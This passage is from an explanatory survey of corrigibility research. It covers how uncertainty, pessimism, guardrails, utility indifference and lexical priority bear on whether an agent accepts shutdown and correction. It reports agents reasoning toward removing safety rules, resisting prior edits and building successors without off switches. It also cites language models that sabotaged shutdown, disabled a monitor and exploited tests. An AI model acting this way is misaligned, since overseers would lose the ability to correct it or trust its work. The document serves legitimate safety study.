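The designer sets α by judging how far the data might depart from the model. In Miller and Dunson's example, experimenters test whether the chance of a certain outcome is exactly 50%, and they want to tolerate errors that shift the observed rate by about two percentage points, which gives α = 1,250. If the observed rate is 51%, an ordinary posterior eventually rejects 50%, while the capped one keeps giving it a high probability. If the observed rate is 56%, both reject it. The cap's main drawback, according to Miller and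 Dunson, is that the posterior can stay wider than necessary, for instance when the model is better than expected.

Even with a permanent variance, the robot keeps asking only about actions whose estimated value is close to zero, as it does when the owner's tastes drift. If the owner never errs and a question lowers the reward by 0.01, the designer would have to cap the evidence at about two readings to keep the robot asking about an action it values at 1. The prior would then always supply a third of the robot's estimate, so the robot would never fully correct for a bad prior.

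The cap does even less for the robot that clears boxes and can't tell which ones hold family papers. With the evidence capped at ten answers, its posterior stays where it was after ten answers. At that point the robot still had real doubt about how much clearing a box was worth, but it already preferred not to ask, because clearing boxes was good under every hypothesis it had left. It would keep asking only if α were below about 1.8, and then it would learn less from a lifetime of its owner's answers than an ordinary robot learns from two.

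### Obeying on a fixed share of steps

A designer could also let the posterior narrow as usual and have the robot follow orders blindly on a random share of steps, say one in five, for as long as it runs. This obedience doesn't depend on what the robot believes, so it doesn't fade as the robot learns. But blind obedience brings no autonomy advantage, so obeying on a fifth of steps removes a fifth of A.

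When the heating robot's model is right, A levels off at 0.54 a night, and the rule reduces it to 0.43. In the summer after a long winter, when the robot wrongly heats the room every night, A is −1.46, and the rule improves it to −1.17. The owner therefore loses 0.11 a night when the robot is right and gains 0.29 when it is wrong, so the rule benefits the owner on average if the chance that the robot is wrong is above 27%.

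The 27% threshold is the same for any share of obedient steps, because the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to that share. So a compromise never has a higher average reward than both extremes. Above 27%, the robot should follow every order, and below 27%, only those it agrees with.

Shutdown is different because the robot has to obey only once. If the owner repeats the order every minute, a robot that obeys one order in five at random has an 89% chance of switching off within ten minutes. Obeying a small share of orders can therefore protect against slow harm, provided the robot leaves both the rule and the switch in place.

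### Acting on the worst plausible reward

Other proposals accept that the posterior will narrow and change the decision rule. The most cautious is to judge each action by the worst value it has under any plausible reward. Take the box of old papers once the robot puts the chance of keepsakes at only 1%, and suppose that asking a reliable owner lowers the reward by 0.1:

| Option | If clutter | If keepsakes | Worst value | Largest loss compared with the best option |
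|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it out | 2 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask first | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A robot that maximises the average value throws the box out, for an expected 1.92. A robot that judges each option by its worst possible value leaves the box, and would do so even if the chance of keepsakes were one in a million. But it doesn't defer to the owner by asking first, because in the worst case the question wastes the owner's time. The robot does ask if it instead minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best option, which is the rule Lazzati and Metelli apply to rewards that data can't tell apart.

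Neither rule uses the 1%, so neither kind of caution fades while keepsakes remain on the list of plausible cases. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. Almost anything a robot could do is terrible under some conceivable reward, and a robot that took all such rewards seriously would do nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

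### Pessimism about the leading hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter limit the list by probability. Their agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what reward it will receive. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a share c of the posterior, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
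3. It draws one world-model and one model of a trusted mentor at random from its posterior, and works out what the mentor would earn. If that beats its own pessimistic estimate by a random margin, or if the pessimistic estimate is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor goes to zero. Some caution lasts, though. Take any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its off switch. With a probability of at least

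1 − (1 − c)/w,

the agent never causes that event for the first time in its whole lifetime, though the mentor might. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The quantity w is the agent's prior probability for a twin of the true model that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No data can separate the two models before the event. An agent that averages over its models can give the twin almost no weight in its decisions. The pessimistic agent avoids the event as long as the twin is among its leading models, so unidentifiability does produce lasting caution in this case.

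The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The agent's models must include the true world and the twin for every event that designers want covered, and its models of the mentor must include the mentor's policy. The rewards it actually receives must always be above some positive minimum. The agent must also compute exact posteriors over all these models, which Cohen and Hutter describe as intractable except for very simple sets of models. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a c of 99.999999%. They note that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action could in practice raise w a great deal.

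The theorem also covers only events that have never happened. It applies to harmless new events as much as to disasters, and it doesn't stop an agent from repeating a harm that has already become routine.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism only to safety. A separate guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The agent can otherwise pursue any reward.

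The guardrail must avoid underestimating the probability of harm without knowing the true theory of the world. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, it can look for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Given enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts, though the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

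For data that aren't independent, such as the record of an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, Bengio and colleagues use a set of theories. A theory is in the set if its posterior probability is at least κ times the combined posterior of itself and all likelier theories. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set. If κ is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the designer wanted 95% confidence, κ would have to be below 0.0005.

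Suppose a robot is 99% sure that a cupboard holds only clutter and sees a 1% chance that it holds only keepsakes. The average probability of harm from emptying it is 1%, so a guardrail that blocked actions only when this average exceeded 5% would let the robot go ahead. A guardrail with κ = 0.0005 keeps the keepsakes theory in the set and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps, where a reward that is too high sets off an explosion and ends the game. With κ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned very little. With κ close to 1, it rejected few, and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The first open problem they list is how to limit this overcaution. Others are how to compute the posteriors,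 define harm in ordinary language, and stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such an estimator, called Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems. That raises the question of whether the estimator is itself safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that it can be, if training only ever rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what its predictions bring about. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

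probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These expectations rest on general arguments about predictors, not on measurements of a particular one.

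The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The 2024 bounds have the same gap, since they require the true theory to have some prior probability. For the robot clearing boxes, the only hypothesis under which clearing is harmful has a posterior probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ after 100 answers. Any set of hypotheses with a practical cutoff would exclude it, so the guardrail would let the robot clear the papers.

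### What excess uncertainty costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a version of the off-switch game to measure how much is lost by keeping a robot's beliefs wide. A designer builds a robot for a customer. The designer doesn't know this customer's preferences but knows how preferences vary among customers. The robot gets one noisy observation of what its customer wants, and the designer can make it more uncertain by telling it that the observation is noisier than it is.

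Δ rises with the robot's variance, but the value to the customer rises only until that variance equals the variance of the true Bayesian posterior, then falls. For instance, once the apple-tree robot's true variance has fallen to 1, waiting for its noisily rational owner loses 0.13, but the robot would still wait if it believed its variance was above 2.

The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it has to decide which one to propose. Suppose customers' values for pasta average 1 and their values for curry average 0, each with variance 1. One customer rates pasta 0 and curry 2, and the noise in each rating has variance 1. A robot that knows the noise level estimates the customer's values as 0.5 for pasta and 1 for curry, so it proposes curry. A robot that assumes a noise variance of 9 estimates 0.9 for pasta and 0.2 for curry, so it proposes pasta. The customer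 can refuse the pasta but still won't get curry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

### Paying the price when the model is probably wrong

That analysis assumes the true posterior comes from a correct model. If the model may be wrong, the designer has to weigh the loss from asking unnecessarily against the loss from failing to ask. In the boxes example, asking about every box loses about 0.16 a box if the robot's belief is right and every box is worth 0.4 to a noisily rational owner. Asking gains 1.8 a box if some boxes hold family papers. Ignoring the owner's time, asking is worthwhile if the designer sees more than about an 8% chance that the robot's belief is wrong in this way. Few designers could honestly put the chance lower for a robot in an ordinary house.

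*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) provides the best evidence that discounting helps a misspecified learner. In its simplest experiment, the correct curve is a flat line. About half the data points scatter around the line and the rest lie exactly on it, but the models assume equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian updating on 100 points overfitted badly when it could choose curves with up to 50 terms. In a related experiment, its average squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 points.

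Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It tries several values and keeps the one for which a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior best predicts each next data point. In the flat-line experiment it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their experiments, most versions of SafeBayes did much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

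But SafeBayes discounts evidence to help a learner settle on its best hypothesis, not to keep the learner in doubt. It selects an η far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior is failing to concentrate. The box-clearing robot's posterior quickly concentrates on "worth 0.4", which is its best predictor of the owner's answers, so SafeBayes would discount the evidence little, if at all. A designer could set η = 0.1 anyway, but the robot would then ask for about 17 answers instead of about two before it started throwing out the family papers.

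## Whether an agent would keep uncertainty imposed on it

A robot with η set to 0.1 is more cautious only while η stays at 0.1. A household robot probably can't change its own settings, but a more capable agent might rewrite its code, train a replacement, or hand the work to a program it has written. Its caution then lasts only if the agent chooses to keep it.

A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it when able to change its own design. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. It builds only successors that value paperclips too, since any others would make fewer. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, is less stable. If "good enough" means worth at least 10, it will approve another satisficer as its successor, but also a maximiser that it expects to achieve 15. Demski, in *Understanding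 Trust*, argues that designers must give an AI safeguards from the start and also make sure that it has no motive to remove them, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people.

### What a cautious rule costs by the agent's own estimate

Suppose the robot with the box of papers puts the chance of keepsakes at 1%, but a rule makes it act as though the chance were 20%. Asking a reliable owner reduces the reward by 0.1.

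| Option | Value at 1%, the robot's own estimate | Value at 20%, the figure it must use |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the box out | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Ask first | 1.88 | 1.50 |

The rule makes the robot ask, and by its own estimate this loses 0.04 a box. In general, let p be the agent's own belief, q the belief it must act on, V_p(a) the value of option a under p, and a_q the best option under q. The agent expects to gain

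max V_p(a) − V_p(a_q)

from removing the rule, where the maximum is over all its options. This can't be negative, because a_q is one of those options. It is positive whenever the rule makes the agent choose something it considers worse. So if a rule makes an agent more careful than it thinks it should be, the agent has a reason to remove it.

If rewriting its code lowered the reward by 0.5, the robot would have a net gain after 13 boxes. It might not need to change its own code, because it could write a simple sorting program without the rule and let that program clear the house.

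The designer may have a good reason for the rule. If the true chance of keepsakes is 20%, asking gains 1.1 per box, so the rule is worth keeping if the designer thinks there is more than about a 3.5% chance that the robot is wrong in this way. The robot can't use this argument, because its 1% estimate already reflects every reason for doubt it knows about.

The robot would keep the rule if it also had to use the 20% figure when choosing its own design. It would then expect a successor without the rule to earn 0.40 a box instead of 1.50. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent might be protected in a similar way, because it tends to avoid events that have never happened. Rewriting itself for the first time would be such an event, provided its models of the world include its own program. But the robot's rule would have to cover every choice that could lead to a less careful successor, including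 what the robot advises its owner to buy next.

### When the wide belief is the only one

A robot that really believes the chance is 20% has no restriction to remove. It would refuse to have its belief changed to 1%, because it would expect the change to lose it 1.1 per box. But its greater uncertainty also makes evidence more valuable to it. If it can find out what is in the box without its owner, it has more reason to avoid shutdown until it has done so.

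Some ways of widening a belief are also easy for the robot to undo. Suppose a designer tells it that its readings have a noise variance of 10 when the true variance is 1. At first the robot will think that a successor assuming a variance of 1 would overreact to evidence. But if it can take 20 readings of the same quantity and revise its noise estimate, it will see that the readings vary far less than it was told.

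A robot that knows the true noise level but discounts its evidence has a reason to stop discounting as soon as it considers future readings, because under its own model, updating at full strength makes the best use of them. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, its variance after 100 readings is 0.091. Another 89 readings would reduce the variance to 0.050 with the discount and 0.010 without it, so the robot would prefer a successor with η = 1.

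A wide prior is more stable because the robot's own reasoning gives it no grounds to reject the prior. This stability helps only if the designer chose the prior well. Yudkowsky, in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, points out that an agent can start with any of many different settings and choose to keep it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and someone who already wanted to kill people might refuse the antidote just as firmly. Similarly, a robot with a prior of 1% and one with a prior of 20% would each keep its prior.

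### Resisting a correction

Yudkowsky therefore argues that an agent will resist edits to its prior much as it would resist edits to a fixed goal. Suppose the owner notices that the robot is too sure of itself and tries to raise its prior for keepsakes from 1% to 20%. The robot estimates that the edit would lose 0.04 a box, the same amount as the rule did. That loss gives it a weak reason to resist, which any real harm from resisting would outweigh.

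*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty is about which drug to use, not about whether the programmers chose the right way to measure success.

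Doubt based on the robot's own errors helps for a while. If the robot discovers that 5% of the boxes it rated 1% likely to hold keepsakes did hold them, it will raise its estimate for such boxes to 5%. Asking is then worth 0.2 more than throwing the box out, so the robot asks by choice and has no reason to remove this caution. But the caution will fade as the robot's record improves.

In his Death in Damascus suggestion, Yudkowsky goes further and describes an agent that expects its conclusions to be wrong even after it has corrected them. The agent might keep this doubt, because it would also distrust any plan to remove it. The difficulty is that the agent must still trust its conclusion that it should shut down. Soares and colleagues also wanted a system that understands it may be flawed, and wrote in 2015 that researchers were nowhere near being able to formalise one.

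Imposed uncertainty has few direct defences. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) comes closest. It studies agents that already have some values while they learn others, and so may manipulate the learning. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive. The solution stops an agent from manipulating its learning, but doesn't stop it from becoming certain once it has learned the values.

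A reader's comment on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* suggests that a system built to defer to human judgement might adopt whatever settings people would endorse on reflection. If its owner wanted it to be more cautious, it would then have a reason to stay cautious. But this assumes that the system already defers, and it relies on the system's own view of what people would endorse.

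### Passing deference to successors

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. They tested a method called utility indifference, which doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down safely. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation

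f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where a is the action it took beforehand. The two cases then have the same expected value. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any U_N just to make a press more or less likely.

But the compensation also covers damage the agent does to its own ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would cost 0.01 of U_N. If the agent skips this, a shutdown is 1,000 worse by U_S, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate, so the agent does so to save the 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

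The same formula rewards the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. If U_N is 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, the agent gains by building an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10.

The indifferent agent won't give up anything to pass its deference on, and the robot under the 20% rule would give up as much as 0.04 per box to avoid doing so. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to pass deference on, no matter how much it must give up, might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

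### Incomplete preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends its version of the off-switch game to people who can't always compare two options. Suppose throwing out a box of school reports is worth +2 to the owner for tidiness and −1 for memories, and the owner has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If the robot requires a yes or no, the owner gives tidiness a weight w and memories 1 − w, so the total is 3w − 1. The answer is yes when w is above 1/3 and no when it is below, so it can change from day to day as w varies.

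Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who can't compare some options looks error-prone to a robot that assumes a single reward, even if the person never makes mistakes. Once the robot is certain of that reward, it stops deferring. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and having the robot learn a separate reward for each thing people care about. One option then beats another only if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

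With this change, they prove that a robot can do no better than defer to a person who never errs, even if it knows all the rewards. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of the rewards, the robot always has a better choice than deferring.

Even then, the theorem allows the robot to defer but doesn't require it to. In the example, throwing the reports out scores (2, −1). Asking scores (0, 0), because the owner keeps the reports unless throwing them out is clearly better. Neither option is better on both scores, so the theorem doesn't rule out throwing the reports out. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that the robot does nothing when it can't compare its options, and this rule stops it from throwing them out.

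### Putting shutdown first

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose lexical priority, which means comparing options on one criterion first and using the next only to break ties. They reach this by asking how large a bonus for obeying shutdown orders would have to be. If the bonus is 100 and resisting earns 3 more per task, a robot obeys with 33 tasks left but resists with 34, because resisting then earns 102. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the robot could no longer choose between tasks, since every option that earned the bonus would be infinitely good.

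With lexical priority, the robot first checks whether an option follows the current instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers the task only when choosing among options that do. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot never blocks a shutdown the person has ordered or causes one they haven't. This holds even when the robot fully knows the reward, because its beliefs about the task matter only at the second stage.

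The proof assumes that the robot receives the instruction correctly and that people don't make mistakes about whether they want a shutdown. Designers should build the priority in rather than hope the robot learns it. If the training data don't record which instruction was in force, the robot learns to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several 2025 language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions, made most of the models more likely to resist.

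The model doesn't stop the robot from undermining the priority. Before anyone orders a shutdown, every option that keeps the robot running passes the first test. Building a faster successor with no off switch also passes, so the robot judges that option only by how well the task would get done. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model and note that an agent that plans ahead might accept a loss now to gain control of the button later. Giving future obedience priority as well would fix this but also bring back the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues.

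### Five ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five utilities and adds them up with weights. The weights differ enough that no gain lower down can make up for acting without approval. These weights satisfy its conditions if the smallest side effect that matters scores −0.5:

| Rank | What the utility rewards | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
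| 1 | Waiting for approval | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| 2 | Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Avoiding side effects | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Acting without approval moves the first utility from 1 to −1, for a loss of 20. Waiting already gets the maximum score for the off switch, so acting could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, from ranks 3 to 5. The agent therefore always waits, whether or not it knows the reward. The drawback is that it asks before every action, including ones it has done a thousand times. Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than doing nothing.

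A second theorem covers many steps and allows for errors in the agent's learning and planning. An unapproved action could now increase every later reward, so each safety margin has to be larger than

2Wγ/(1 − γ),

where W is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the discount factor. The ranking keeps the smallest margin below a fifth of W, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward at the next step at less than a tenth of the same reward now. At γ = 1/12, its limit on the chance of failure over ten steps also multiplies the error by more than five billion, so the limit is useful only if the errors are minute.

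The theorem covers successors by assuming that every new agent copies the five utilities. The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent its own reason to keep them, by counting any change to its values as a side effect. But the side-effect score is an average, so if it covers ten items, abandoning the ranking scores only −0.1. With the example weight of 5, that is a loss of 0.5, less than the 2 the agent might gain on the task. The weight would have to be above 20 for the loss to exceed that gain. The agent would still need its owner's approval, but the owner couldn't always check what they were approving. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

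### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* changes a goal so that the agent accepts further changes to it, including shutdown. The method gives the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty. It then scores each action by its expected value under the original goal if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and cares about nothing later.

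Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a target, the direct route carries a 50% chance of a shutdown request, and a detour that disables such requests costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
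| Take the detour and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. If designers had only banned it from refusing shutdown, it would have taken the detour, much as the robot in Carey's games bypassed its hard-coded button.

The main theorem applies to any goal that doesn't include preserving that goal as an end in itself. It shows that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates sent through approved channels and performs as well as before until the first request. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. Blocking the channel must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it would have no reason to prefer leaving the channel open. The result doesn't depend on doubt about the reward, so it holds even when the agent knows the reward fully, and it also holds when the agent's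 goal is mistaken.

The transformed goal also gives the agent no incentive to rewrite itself, because the score arrives before any change could take effect and already assumes that the agent will keep pursuing the original goal. Successors are harder to deal with, because the score includes whatever the original goal would gain from a new agent. Creating a fast successor that nobody could switch off might therefore score very well. An extended version subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating such an agent, and a further theorem shows that the property then passes from one generation to the next. But designers need a list of the actions that create such agents, and the paper suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on a goal that would resist updates.

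In an experiment, three language models could complete coding tasks only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut down any model whose reasoning showed that it intended to do so. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1% of the time and almost never tried to disguise their reasoning, but they still exploited the tests in 92% of cases.
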